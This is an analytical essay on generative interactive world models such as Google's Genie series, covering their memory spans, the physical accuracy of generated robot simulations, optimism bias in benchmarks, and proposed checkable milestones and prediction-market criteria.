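| Genie 2, December 2024 | 10 to 20 seconds, typically | Coherence span | *Google’s new AI model creates video game worlds in real time* |
| Genie 2 | Up to 60 seconds | Session length, in theory | Engadget |
| Genie 2 | About 10 seconds | Memory span | TechTalks |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | "A few minutes" | Session length and coherence span | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
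| Genie 3 | One minute | Memory span | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie, January 2026 | 60 seconds | Session length | Google |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | Up to two minutes | Coherence span, or possibly memory span | The Indian Express |
| Genie 4 | "A few minutes" | Session length | Google DeepMind |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie, November 2026 | Three minutes | Session length | Google |

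The table's duration figures for Genie 3 fall between August 2025 and January 2026 and then triple to three minutes in November, probably because Google first offered subscribers less than the model could do and later offered them more. The model itself may have changed too, since the November update included other improvements to Genie 3, but three minutes is no more than its developers had claimed fifteen months earlier.

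It is harder to tell what the two-minute figure for Genie 4 measures. The Indian Express reports that it is double the predecessor's limit, which would make that limit one minute. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed that Genie 3 stayed largely consistent for several minutes. They gave one minute as the length of its visual memory, which was also the length of a session in Project Genie. So "double" may describe memory, or it may compare the new model's consistency with the old product's session limit. Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4 doesn't settle the question, because it gives no memory span. TechTalks had similarly confused consistency with memory in 2025, when it credited Genie 3 with a memory of several minutes.

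If the two minutes refer to memory, the Genie line has gone from about 10 seconds to one minute to two minutes in just under two years. If they refer to coherence, Genie 4 shows no clear advance over what Google claimed for Genie 3, and its memory span is unknown. Either way, the models are still far from sustaining a world for hours, which Google DeepMind believes Genie must do to be truly useful, according to Engadget.

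Session length could reach an hour before either of the other two durations does. Since November 2026, Project Genie users have been able to link several Genie 3 worlds into a longer journey. Twenty worlds of three minutes each would fill an hour, though Google didn't say in its announcement whether a later world retains anything from an earlier one.

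## Whether generated worlds are accurate enough to learn from

Accuracy, the last of the five properties, covers both appearance, or whether a viewer would take the picture for footage of a real place, and consequence, or whether actions lead to the results they would have in reality. A generated world can stay sharp for an hour and keep every wall in place but still be wrong about what happens when someone drops a cup.

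A generated world used for play only has to look convincing and keep the same rules over time. If the shiba inu in the meadow jumps twice as high as a real dog, the player gets used to it, as players do with the unrealistic physics of ordinary games. But a robot that practises in a generated kitchen has to pick up a real cup afterwards. If the generated cup sticks to the gripper, the robot may learn a grip that drops real cups.

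### A grasp that never happened

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with recordings of real robots. In one recording, a robot reaches for a piece of fruit, closes its gripper and misses. A world model given the same starting picture and commands generated a convincing video in which the gripper picks the fruit up.

An agent that learns by trial and error could exploit this mistake. Suppose a robot can grasp fruit carefully or sloppily, and training rewards it for every piece it picks up. The numbers below are invented.

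| | Careful grasp | Sloppy grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per minute | 12 | 30 |
| Success rate in reality | 90% | 20% |
| Success rate in the world model | 95% | 95% |
| Fruit per minute in reality | 10.8 | 6 |
| Fruit per minute in the world model | 11.4 | 28.5 |

Training in the world model would favour the sloppy grasp, and the real robot would then pick up 44% less fruit than with the careful grasp. The model's near-accuracy about careful grasps doesn't prevent this, because training moves the agent toward actions whose results the model overestimates. A world model used for training therefore has to be accurate about the actions an agent might discover, as well as the ones people usually take.

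Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this kind of error optimism bias and define it as

OB = P(the model shows success | the action would fail in reality)

For the sloppy grasp, OB is about 94% if the model also shows success whenever the real grasp would succeed. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training data, because most robot recordings are successful demonstrations and the people who compile datasets often filter out failures. To test for the bias, they altered successful action sequences so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. They found the bias in all 12 model configurations they tested, and larger models didn't reliably follow actions better.

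### Laws or similar cases

A model that had learned the laws of motion would predict a missed grasp even if it had never seen one. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models learn such laws. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator, so they knew the correct outcome for every video and controlled what the models had seen.

In the simplest test, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. The model is given three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. For speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos, the largest of three models had an average velocity error of 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that the measuring method produces. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the training set grew from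 30,000 to 3 million videos, the medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

The mistakes suggest that the models imitated the most similar training videos. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls moving in both directions. When they then showed it a slow ball rolling right, the ball sometimes turned around and rolled left. In another test, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls.

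The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of objects, four at a time, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten of these for testing. With 6 combinations in the training data, human judges found 67% of the test videos physically abnormal. That share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and to 10% with 60. The total number of videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

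These experiments are two years old and used small models. The largest had 456 million parameters, compared with 10.1 billion for the part of the first Genie that predicts frames, and none was trained on ordinary video. A model trained on much of the internet's video will encounter fewer situations unlike its training data. But *World Models*, a survey published in June 2026, similarly describes current video models as capturing regularities, such as that objects generally fall, without enforcing physical laws. It leaves open whether training on video can ever be enough or whether a model also has to learn from interventions.

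For training agents, the range of situations covered by a world model's training data may matter more than whether the model has learned physics. A model that imitates similar cases can be accurate wherever its data includes enough of them. Failed grasps are a problem because they are common in a robot's early attempts but rare in the model's training data.

### Testing what an action causes

Many physics benchmarks can't detect when a generated video shows a robot grasping an object it should have missed. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys. Objects shouldn't move without a force, deform irregularly, pass through each other or float, and liquids should flow naturally. A video of a gripper wrongly lifting a piece of fruit can obey all five. Xu and colleagues noted in June 2026 that existing physics tests rarely check whether a user's action should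 have a specific physical effect.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 check the accuracy of world models by carrying out the same actions in a model and in a reference. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the game engine Unity as the reference. In its domino scene, a ball should roll, hit its target, knock it over and set off a cascade. Project Genie, which then ran on Genie 3, showed the whole sequence correctly in 3 of 15 runs. An AI judge scored the videos and passed Unity's own footage in only 13 of 15 runs, so some of the failures may be judging errors, but the gap is too large to be chance.

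When asked about one stage of the chain at a time, the judge answered 90% of its questions correctly from Project Genie's videos and 100% from Unity's. If each of the four stages had an independent 90% chance of being right, about 66% of the chains would have been right throughout, but only 20% were. For an agent that has to plan several steps ahead, a generated world may therefore be much less useful than short clips from it suggest.

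Hu and colleagues also found large errors in worlds that looked fine. In a billiards scene generated by Project Genie and Matrix-Game 2.0, the ball stopped, on average, less than a metre from where it should have. But the models' errors in momentum and energy were around 25%, compared with 5% when the team measured Unity's own video the same way. Waypoint-1.5 produced the steadiest shadows of the six systems tested, yet the shadows of different objects implied sun directions about 98 degrees apart.

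Unity only approximates reality, and several employees of the company that sells it helped create the benchmark. Duan and colleagues used real recordings instead. They replayed the recorded commands in seven models and compared the results with what the robots, or in some cases human hands, had done. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Episodes lasted about two minutes, except in a separate set driven by an AI policy, and about 40% of the attempts in them failed.

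The table shows scores out of 100 for five models on one robot, the AgiBot G2. "Outcome" measures whether each attempt ended as it did in reality, and "alignment" measures whether the arm and the objects were in the right places along the way.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode | Alignment, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
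| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 29.4 |

GE-Sim 2.0 reproduces the robot's movements well but their outcomes less reliably. Its outcome score for full episodes is roughly 60%. A model that always showed success would match the basic result about as often, because 40% of the attempts failed. The comparison is loose because the score averages several criteria per attempt, some of which hold whether or not the attempt succeeds. GE-Sim also had an advantage because its developers had already trained it on a similar AgiBot robot. On a different robot, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 20 points to 7.

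Both benchmarks evaluate one future at a time. *OneWorld* (2026) also requires all the futures generated from one starting picture to share the same physics. If a box slides as though empty when the robot pushes it left, it shouldn't behave as though full when the robot pushes it right. Two videos with this inconsistency could each pass a physics test, but a robot couldn't learn the box's weight from them.

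### Policies trained in generated worlds

A more direct test than comparing videos is to train a robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, in a generated world and then run it on the real robot. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* with a two-armed robot, on tasks such as placing a mug on a plate, threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces.

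For each real task, the team spent around six hours recording about 600 short episodes of a person moving the robot around freely. They trained a small world model on these recordings, adding noise to the past frames as GameNGen's developers had done. The model generates 128×128-pixel images at 15 frames per second on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. A person then operated the generated robot with a hand-held device, making it grasp a generated mug, and the team saved these sessions as demonstrations for the policies to imitate.

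Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, which were generated, real or a mix of both. The table gives average task scores for three kinds of policy.

| Policy | Generated demonstrations only | Real demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| DP (Diffusion Policy) | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Generated demonstrations worked about as well as real ones for DP and ACT. Wang and colleagues describe the results as comparable overall, but π0.5 scored almost 16 points lower with generated demonstrations, and its score generally rose with the share of real data. They ran each policy only ten times per real task, so differences of a few points mean little.

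The team also tested whether the simulator can predict which policies will work. They ran policies from 20 starting positions per task, both in the simulator and on the real robot, and the two sets of results had correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 across four tasks. On three of the tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator, which is consistent with optimism bias. A developer could use such a simulator to choose between two policies but couldn't rely on the success rate it gives for either.

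This is the best evidence so far that a generated world can stand in for a real one, but it covers a narrow case. The model had been trained on hours of recordings of the table, the robot and the objects. The policies also imitated a person, who had no reason to look for loopholes, so the experiment didn't test the danger in the fruit example. The ten minutes of video that Wang and colleagues advertise show that the picture stays stable, but they compared generated video with real footage over only 19.2 seconds.

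Dreamer 4, the latest agent in the Dreamer line, learned by trial and error inside its world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on recorded Minecraft play and let the agent practise in the model's predictions. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft requires a long chain of steps, from collecting wood to mining with an iron pickaxe, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the game itself. It clearly outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, while using a hundredth of the data. It also did better than agents that only imitated the recordings, so it learned something useful from practising in the model.

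Dreamer 4 therefore shows that an agent can practise in a learned world without merely learning to exploit the model's errors. However, Minecraft is made of blocks that follow exact rules, and obtaining a diamond for the first time is easier than obtaining one reliably. When Wang and colleagues trained a community version of Dreamer 4's model on their robot recordings, its videos were less accurate than their own model's. Mugs and ropes may be harder to predict than blocks, although Dreamer 4's developers might have got better results from the model.

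### Demonstrations without a reference

None of these policies learned in a general world model such as Genie, which can generate a kitchen that nobody has filmed. Google has used Genie with agents, robots and cars, but the best-known examples are demonstrations.

SIMA 2 is the successor to SIMA, the agent that Google tested in Genie 3. It takes recent frames as input and produces reasoning, dialogue and actions. *SIMA 2: A Generalist Embodied Agent for Virtual Worlds* (2025) describes the agent's assessment in Genie 3 worlds as qualitative. The agent coped with photorealistic places that couldn't have been in its training data. This is evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar scenes, but it doesn't show that the scenes were accurate, because a generated street has no original to compare it with.

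Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced a simulator built on Genie 3 in February 2026. Waymo (2026) says the simulator generates both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that its cars also use. In one example, the simulation follows a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and then continues in generated images. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company uses such scenarios to train its driving software.

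Waymo can compare ordinary generated traffic with its recorded drives, but the model's main appeal is simulating rarer events. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that it lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". The examples in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* include elephants and tornadoes. If the findings of Kang and colleagues carry over to large models, simulations of an elephant on a road should be fairly reliable, since the scene is a new combination of familiar things. Simulations of how a car handles in a tornado's wind are more doubtful, because few videos show it.

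In the Gemini Robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon passes a robot's plan to Genie 4 as captions. Google DeepMind says this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but the experiment is further from a test against reality, since the company reports no success rates and no trial on a physical robot.

That leaves the most important things untested. As with the dog on the porch, the captions can supply the outcome, but a real robot has to bring it about with motor commands that may fail. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem with a falling apple, which a model may show because it has learned how apples move or because the prompt described it. In another of Google DeepMind's examples for Genie 4, a robot arm dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks, which were specified in the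 prompt. To test the robotics simulation, researchers would have to give Genie 4 a plan that fails on a real robot and see whether it also fails in the generated world.

### From generated worlds to AGI

Google DeepMind hopes these systems will do much more than improve robot training. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models "a key stepping stone along the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, because they allow agents to train in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". The company repeated the claim for Genie 4. The argument depends on four claims.

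The claim assumes that AGI requires agents that learn by acting in many different environments. Someone who thinks an AI system could become general through text and code alone would reject that assumption. The claim is also hard to test because AGI has no official definition, as Eric Hal Schwartz points out in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*.

It also assumes that the real world can't supply enough experience. This is the least controversial part, because robots are slow and expensive to run, and nobody, including Waymo, can stage thousands of crashes.

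World models can supply some of the missing experience, but not in the unlimited variety claimed for them. Genie can generate a new world from every prompt, but sessions last a few minutes, and the training videos limit how much the worlds vary in both scenery and behaviour. For example, it could generate a thousand different kitchens in which a cup never slips.

Finally, what agents learn in generated worlds has to work in the real world. The main objection to the argument is that a generated world has no ground truth to correct it. When a real robot misses a piece of fruit, the fruit stays on the table whatever the robot predicted. In a generated world, the model's prediction determines what happens, so an agent trained on a wrong prediction never finds out that it was wrong. Schwartz warns that such an agent could become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation.

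The objection is most serious for the discoveries that Google DeepMind most hopes for. According to TechTalks, Parker-Holder wants a "Move 37 moment" for agents that act in physical environments. Move 37 was a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no strong human player would have expected. AlphaGo's practice games were reliable because the rules of Go are exact and always determine who won. There is no such guarantee that a surprising way to stack boxes in a generated warehouse would work in a real one. It would also be unlike anything in the training videos, and the model's predictions are least reliable in such cases.

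TechTalks reports second-hand that Genie 3's lead researchers concede that success in a generated world doesn't guarantee success in reality, but say that failure there can show that an agent is unreliable. This is reasonable for testing, but an agent may also fail because the generated world is wrong, so someone has to check each failure. It doesn't support the argument about AGI, which needs agents to learn in these worlds.

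Another possible reply is that training in varied worlds cancels out their errors, though variety can't remove an error that all the worlds share, and optimism bias appears to be one. If every generated world is wrong in a different way, an agent can succeed in all of them only by learning what they have in common, which should be what they share with reality. Engineers who train robots in conventional simulators deliberately vary the physics for this reason.

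The most convincing reply is that the ground truth can come from outside the world model. Wang and colleagues trained their model on real recordings and tested its policies on a real robot, and Duan and colleagues included failed attempts in their training data so that models could learn what failure looks like. Developers could repeatedly test policies on a real robot and use each failure to correct the world model. So far, however, this correction has required hours of real recordings for each task, and generated worlds were supposed to make up for a shortage of such recordings.

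## Turning progress into milestones that can be checked

In the summer of 2025, a forecaster might have predicted that a general world model would keep a world consistent for two minutes by the end of 2026. Genie 3's developers claimed several minutes that August, which would have been enough to meet the prediction. But TechSpot reports that Google said at the 2026 Game Developers Conference that Genie 3 stayed consistent for around a minute, up from a few seconds in the first release. By that account, the prediction was still open. Genie 4 followed in October 2026 with two minutes, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

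So the prediction came true in either August 2025 or October 2026, and people who give different dates may each be right under their own definition of "consistent".

### What a milestone needs

People can settle a forecast without an argument if it specifies a threshold, a test procedure, a judge and a deadline. The prediction above had a deadline but only part of a threshold, because it specified two minutes without quantifying "consistent".

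A threshold should include how often the system has to succeed. Developers show their best runs, so "a world that lasts an hour" could mean one lucky session in a thousand. Requiring 18 successes in 20 attempts is much stricter. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would have about a 92% chance of passing this test, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would have about a 4% chance.

The meaning of a score depends on how the test is run. The obvious test of memory is to leave a place, return, and measure how similar the two pictures are. *R2M-Bench* (2026) points out that this can reward "conservative rendering". A model whose scenes hardly change will produce similar pictures at any two moments, whether or not it remembers anything. The benchmark therefore also measures how similar nearby frames are, and gives credit only for consistency specific to the return.

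The judge should be independent of the developer and should assess exactly what was forecast. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) introduces a world model and compares it with Genie 3, LingBot-World 2.0 and Happy Oyster on 280 test cases. Three people compare the results in pairs and choose the better one, including for memory. These comparisons are easy for people to make, but they can't establish whether a model's memory is good enough, because one model can be chosen over another even when both have poor memory. Software judges can apply a fixed standard, but they make mistakes too. WMEval's judge, for example, rejected some of the reference engine's own footage.

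Forecasters who set a deadline have to specify whether a laboratory demonstration counts or only a product. For typed events in Genie 3, the demonstration and the product were more than fifteen months apart.

### Two roadmaps

In *Position*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that interactive video models should become the core of future game engines and rank such engines on five levels. A 2026 version of the paper lists observable criteria for each level.

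| Level | Main requirement | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No generative AI in any stage of production | Only if the studio discloses how it worked |
| L1 | AI helps to make assets such as textures and dialogue, and people select the results | Only if the studio discloses how it worked |
| L2 | The engine generates physically plausible responses to players in real time | Partly |
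| L3 | Causes keep their effects for more than ten minutes | Mostly |
| L4 | The world develops social structures or rules of its own | No |

For L2, the paper suggests a delay of less than 150 milliseconds between an input and its visible effect, which anyone can measure by filming a keyboard and a screen together. The engine also has to handle interactions that were absent from its training data, such as slicing a pumpkin with a sword, but only someone with access to that data can tell whether an interaction was absent. L2 also requires a passing score on an established physics benchmark, but the paper doesn't specify the score.

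The best test in either roadmap is the L3 requirement that a character the player kills in the first minute should not reappear in the eleventh. Anyone with access to the system could try this, although the paper doesn't include a required success rate. Other L3 criteria, such as "plausible long-horizon consequences", depend more on the judge's interpretation. Yu and colleagues say that defining workable criteria for L4 is an open research problem.

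The paper also describes its criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends adjusting the numbers as hardware improves. Such adjustments make sense for a research agenda but cause problems for forecasters. For example, the paper tentatively expects L2 three to five years from 2026, but nobody could score that forecast if the latency limit fell to 80 milliseconds in the meantime.

Bai and colleagues, whose strict definition of a "true world model" came up earlier, lay out five stages but give no numerical thresholds for them. The first two, mask-based models and unified models, describe how a model is built, which outsiders can check for published designs but usually not for commercial ones.

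The interactive generative model stage is easy to verify with a keyboard, but it is also too easy to pass. Its examples include GameGAN, from 2020, and even TextWorld, a 2018 platform for text adventures. The "memory and consistency" stage is a list of techniques with no minimum memory span.

True world models, the final stage, have three properties: persistence, agency and emergence. Persistence means that the world and its history exist independently of any one user's session. The paper proposes no test for persistence, but a simple one would be for a user to pile up stones beside the log cabin, log out, and have a friend look for them the next day from another account. Agency requires several inhabitants with their own goals, but an observer can't easily tell whether a character has a goal or only moves as though it did. Emergence raises the same problem as L4.

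Bai and colleagues list evaluation among the unsolved problems of this stage. When a model generates its own history, there is no outside record to check that history against. The user can still check the stones, because the user knows where they were.

### Rules written for money

Prediction markets need more precise rules than roadmaps, because traders lose money if a question resolves in an unexpected way. On Manifold, a site where people trade mostly in play money, the user who writes a question normally also decides the outcome. In early 2024 a user called CDBiddulph opened several markets on generated games. Manifold's *Will a video game with AI-rendered graphics get 1 million downloads* has versions for 2026, 2030 and 2038, among others. Manifold's *When will AI-rendered video games have 1 million paid users?* came later and replaces downloads with paying users. The markets share most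 of their criteria:

- An AI renders the graphics in real time for at least half of an average playthrough.
- It generates at least one image per second while it does so.
- The images generally depend on the player's very recent actions.
- The AI generates the video more or less from scratch.
- The game reaches a million downloads or, in the later market, a million people who have ever paid for it.

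The later market counts customers across several games, including each person only once. If the figures are missing, the creator can wait or ask the company. The creator promised not to bet in this market but reserved the right to bet in at least two of the others, which is a weakness because the creator also decides how they resolve.

### Hard cases

Nvidia's DLSS software upscales images and can also insert extra frames. One trader in Manifold's 2038 market calculated that a game using it was already seven-eighths AI-rendered. This is correct if the engine draws a quarter of the pixels in every second frame, which is one-eighth of the total. Such a game easily passes the one-half threshold for share of pixels, runs at far more than one image per second and responds to the player. It fails only the requirement to generate the video from scratch, and the creator ruled that it didn't count.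 In Manifold's 2026 version, a trader who had placed an order for YES shares asked about DLSS again, having missed the phrase about filling in frames. The creator then promised to make the wording more concrete.

The creator found it harder to decide whether games that use Gaussian splats should count. A game that displays a scan of a real place clearly doesn't, because it generates nothing new. But an AI could also generate an original splat scene and use views of it as a reference while generating enemies that run around in it. The creator decided that this probably wouldn't count either, because a fixed scene limits what can happen, for example when a player wants to destroy a building. This ruling may look wrong later, because the first popular generated game could well be a hybrid. Google DeepMind expects to combine generated pictures with code, and other developers already use stored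 geometry to improve memory.

Another trader had bet on illustrated stories, in which the player makes a decision and the AI draws and animates a new picture. The market's creator replied that if a player takes ten seconds to decide, only about a tenth of the images depend on a recent action. The trader objected that players of any game choose how long to wait between actions, then sold the shares. The creator had meant games such as platformers and shooters, but the phrase "very recent actions" doesn't make that clear.

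By late 2024, traders in the paid-users market were worried about how subscriptions would count. One sold out because they expected "some barely working demo" for paying subscribers to resolve the question after a million people had each played it once. Another asked whether an experimental game included in OpenAI's paid plan would count. The creator said it would if a million subscribers actually tried it. The trader called the criteria "way too broad", and the creator replied that the case was unlikely.

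A similar case arose little more than a year later. In January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, which Rivas and colleagues call an "experimental research prototype", to its AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. Subscribers pay for a bundle of Google services, and some may never have opened Project Genie. Under the ruling, the outcome depends on how many of them have opened it, which only Google knows.

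### A million users in three days

Oasis, the imitation of Minecraft, satisfies every technical criterion. A network generates every frame, the frames respond to the keyboard, and the demo ran at 20 frames per second, although at only 360×360 pixels, according to *No Game Engine Required*. Campbell and Lai report that Oasis had a million users in its first three days. Buntz (2025), in *Google's Genie 3 breaks through the real-time barrier for AI world models*, gives just over three days and attributes the claim to Decart, which made Oasis. Both figures probably come from Decart, and a "user" could be anyone who opened the web page.

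The creator later wrote that Oasis had already resolved an earlier version of the question, and that the paid-users market existed because Oasis was "kind of an edge case". If the earlier version was one of the download markets, visiting a web page must have counted as a download.

One trader complained, "That's a toy, not a video game," and said this was why nobody had paid for it. NYU's *The first entirely AI-generated video game is insanely weird and fun* reports that Julian Togelius, a games researcher at the university, called the approach "an answer in search of a question." He found Oasis too inconsistent for conventional gaming, though he saw potential in it for game development. None of the criteria measures what these critics found missing. A million people can try something once out of curiosity, and the rules don't require any of them to return.

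Other markets use Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, to judge quality. Manifold's *Will a major video game released in 2026 have NPC dialogue generated* requires a game to be on Steam, cost at least $59.99 two months after release and have a "Very Positive" rating by then. Another Manifold market, on generated content within games, requires a place among Steam's ten most-played titles. Anyone can check these criteria, but they would exclude a hit that runs in a browser. Solflare's *Will xAI release a video game before 2027?* is much broader and would include a drawing app, because it defines a video game as an interactive digital experience in which the user's input directly influences what appears on screen.

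### Six milestones

The six milestones proposed below draw on both roadmaps and the disputes over the markets. For each one, a learned model must generate every frame from earlier frames and the latest action. It may use code, a language model or stored geometry, but it doesn't qualify if a conventional engine has already drawn the objects in view. Outside testers choose the prompts and routes, and every attempt counts. A private demonstration qualifies only if the developer gives these testers access.

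*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest benchmark for two of the milestones. It sends the camera away from a place and back, often several times.

| Milestone | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Nearest benchmark of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 95% of key presses take effect on screen within 150 milliseconds, at 24 frames per second | Likely in laboratories, unverified in products | WorldMark |
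| Hour-long session | 18 of 20 sessions last 60 minutes without visible decay or loss of control | Not demonstrated | WorldRoamBench |
| Return after thirty minutes | 18 of 20 places are still correct on two successive returns | Not demonstrated | WorldMemBench, static cases |
| Change out of sight | 18 of 20 events have the right result after ten minutes out of view | Not demonstrated | WorldMemBench, dynamic cases |
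| A game that people keep playing | A daily peak of at least 10,000 simultaneous players throughout the sixth month after release | No known example | None; Hy-Nomas-Bench at least uses human judges |
| An agent that does better in reality | At least 90% of practice in generated worlds, and a real success rate 10 percentage points higher than without them | Not demonstrated | WorldOracle |

A forecaster can combine any of these with a deadline, but several deadlines are better than one. The paid-users market has a separate probability for each year from 2025 to 2031, which shows both whether and when traders expect the event.

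Existing benchmarks cover much shorter periods than the milestones do. None of the 14 that Zhou and colleagues compare uses videos longer than 60 seconds. *MIND* (2026), which describes itself as the first benchmark to test return visits in open-ended worlds, uses videos of about 5 to 10 seconds. Some of the tests below therefore apply a benchmark's method over a longer period, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

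**Prompt response.** Testers in several countries film a keyboard and a screen with a high-speed camera and record 1,000 key presses. The 150-millisecond limit comes from L2. It leaves ample time in a laboratory but not in a product, because network delay can take up most of it for a distant user. Apple's faster version of LingBot stays well within the limit, but Google was still working on Genie's camera latency in November. WorldMark scores response latency, according to Xu and colleagues, but it uses the motion in the generated video, so the score excludes network delay.

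The **hour-long session** milestone includes a check for decay. Viewers see two ten-second clips from the same session, one from the first five minutes and one from the last five, and guess which came later. A session passes if they are right in at most 60 of 100 comparisons. This is similar to the test that compared GameNGen with real Doom, but it doesn't need a real game.

The user must also still be in control at the end. WorldRoamBench, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, has a suitable measure, called strict accuracy:

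Acc = (1/T) Σ [âₜ = aₜ]

Here aₜ is the command at step t, âₜ is the movement that software infers from the video, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the user presses W and the view moves forward but also swings right, the step counts as a failure. Comparing only the overall path would be more lenient, because a model can fail to respond to one key press, move too far on the next and still end up in roughly the right place. Strict accuracy in the last five minutes should be at least 90% of its value in the first five.

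Project Genie's sessions are too short to attempt this milestone, and linking worlds together doesn't help because each link starts a new world. WorldRoamBench's tests last at most a sixtieth of the required time, and even at that length, Xu and colleagues found no model that was reliable on control, picture quality, physics and memory together.

In the **thirty-minute return** test, the tester writes down ten objects and their positions, leaves for thirty minutes, returns, and then repeats the trip. A place passes if at least nine of the ten objects are in their original positions on both returns. The test requires two returns because Zhou and colleagues found that memory gets worse after the first.

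Two of their rules are worth copying. They compare every return with the original view, not the previous return, because otherwise a woodpile could lose one log per visit and pass each time until nothing was left. They also score a return as zero if the person or object being checked can't be found, so a model can't raise its score by failing to bring the user back.

World Labs' RTFM might already pass in a static scene, but the company has published no measurements. Zhou and colleagues' own tests last about 20 to 35 seconds.

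**Change out of sight.** A model could pass the previous test by freezing the scene. HY-WorldPlay scored best of nine models on all seven measures of static memory in WorldMemBench, but it started only 31.7% of the requested events. Zhou and colleagues cite two other benchmarks on which models with good spatial consistency also tended to keep their scenes static.

For this milestone, the tester sets something in motion, such as a candle burning down, writes down what should happen, and looks away for ten minutes, a figure taken from L3. In some of the 20 cases nothing should change, so that a model can't pass by altering everything. WorldMemBench has 60 cases of this kind and checks separately whether an event begins and whether it continues properly. Its automatic scores for these cases agree fairly well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.73), but a forecast with money at stake would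 still need human judges.

**A game that people keep playing.** Steam publishes player counts, and an independent audience-measurement firm could supply them for a browser game. The six-month wait excludes successes like that of Oasis, which drew a million users in three days, because early numbers are weak evidence of how many people would stay. The threshold also tests cost indirectly, since keeping 10,000 people playing at once around the clock would cost $240,000 to $480,000 per day at Odyssey's 2025 rates.

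Campbell and Lai expect video-based world models to become practical for production-quality games only once they stay consistent "over many interactions and hours", which would place this milestone after the previous three. The order isn't certain, because a game about a dream in which places change whenever the player looks away might find an audience before anyone solves the memory problem.

In Hy-Nomas-Bench, people judge whether a model follows instructions, obeys physics, responds to the camera and remembers places, but their answers don't show whether they would play again the next day.

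One milestone is an agent that does better in reality because it practised in generated worlds. To test this, an independent laboratory trains two versions of a robot's policy with the same real recordings and the same amount of computing. One version also practises in generated worlds, which supply at least 90% of its experience. Each version then makes 400 attempts at the same set of tasks on a real robot. At that number, chance would rarely produce a gap in success rates of more than 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 is convincing. The recordings used to train the world model count as real recordings for both versions, because otherwise the comparison could leave out the hours of filming that the generated worlds required.

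Wang and colleagues came closest with a real robot, but their generated demonstrations at best matched real ones, and Dreamer 4 succeeded only in Minecraft. Decart now offers a world model for training and evaluating robots. *Introducing Oasis 3* advertises three synchronised camera views and generation that is "100x more efficient". Efficient generation would make the experiment cheaper, but we can't predict the result from it.

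WorldOracle is the closest benchmark, but it tests the simulator rather than the trained robot. A model could score well on it and still have one loophole that a policy learns to exploit, so the 400 real attempts are still necessary.

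## What was predicted and how it turned out

Few public predictions about generated worlds specify a threshold, a test and a judge. Some give a date but no checkable event, and others are just investors moving money without giving a date. Most can still be compared with what had happened by December 2026. Here, a forecast is too early if its deadline passed without the event, and too late if the event came before the forecaster expected it.

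### Jensen Huang's decade

At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2024, Bilawal Sidhu asked the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how far away we were from a world where "every pixel is generated at real-time frame rates" (Tom's Hardware, *RTX off, AI on*, 2024). Huang said that once a technology becomes practical, its S-curve (its slow start, rapid spread and levelling off) takes no more than a decade. He guessed that this technology was already two years into its curve, and said that Sidhu's scenario would be "largely the case" within five to ten years.

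That gives a window from March 2029 to March 2034. Huang's own rule points to 2032, ten years after the start he assumed. Neither date has arrived, but there are at least three ways to read what he predicted:

- If a pixel counts as generated whenever a neural network fills it in, the forecast was nearly true already. Nvidia's DLSS can produce seven of every eight pixels in an ordinary game, by the Manifold trader's calculation.
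- If one system had to generate everything on screen in real time, GameNGen did so for Doom in 2024 and Genie 3 did so for worlds of all kinds in August 2025. Huang was then too late by at least three and a half years.
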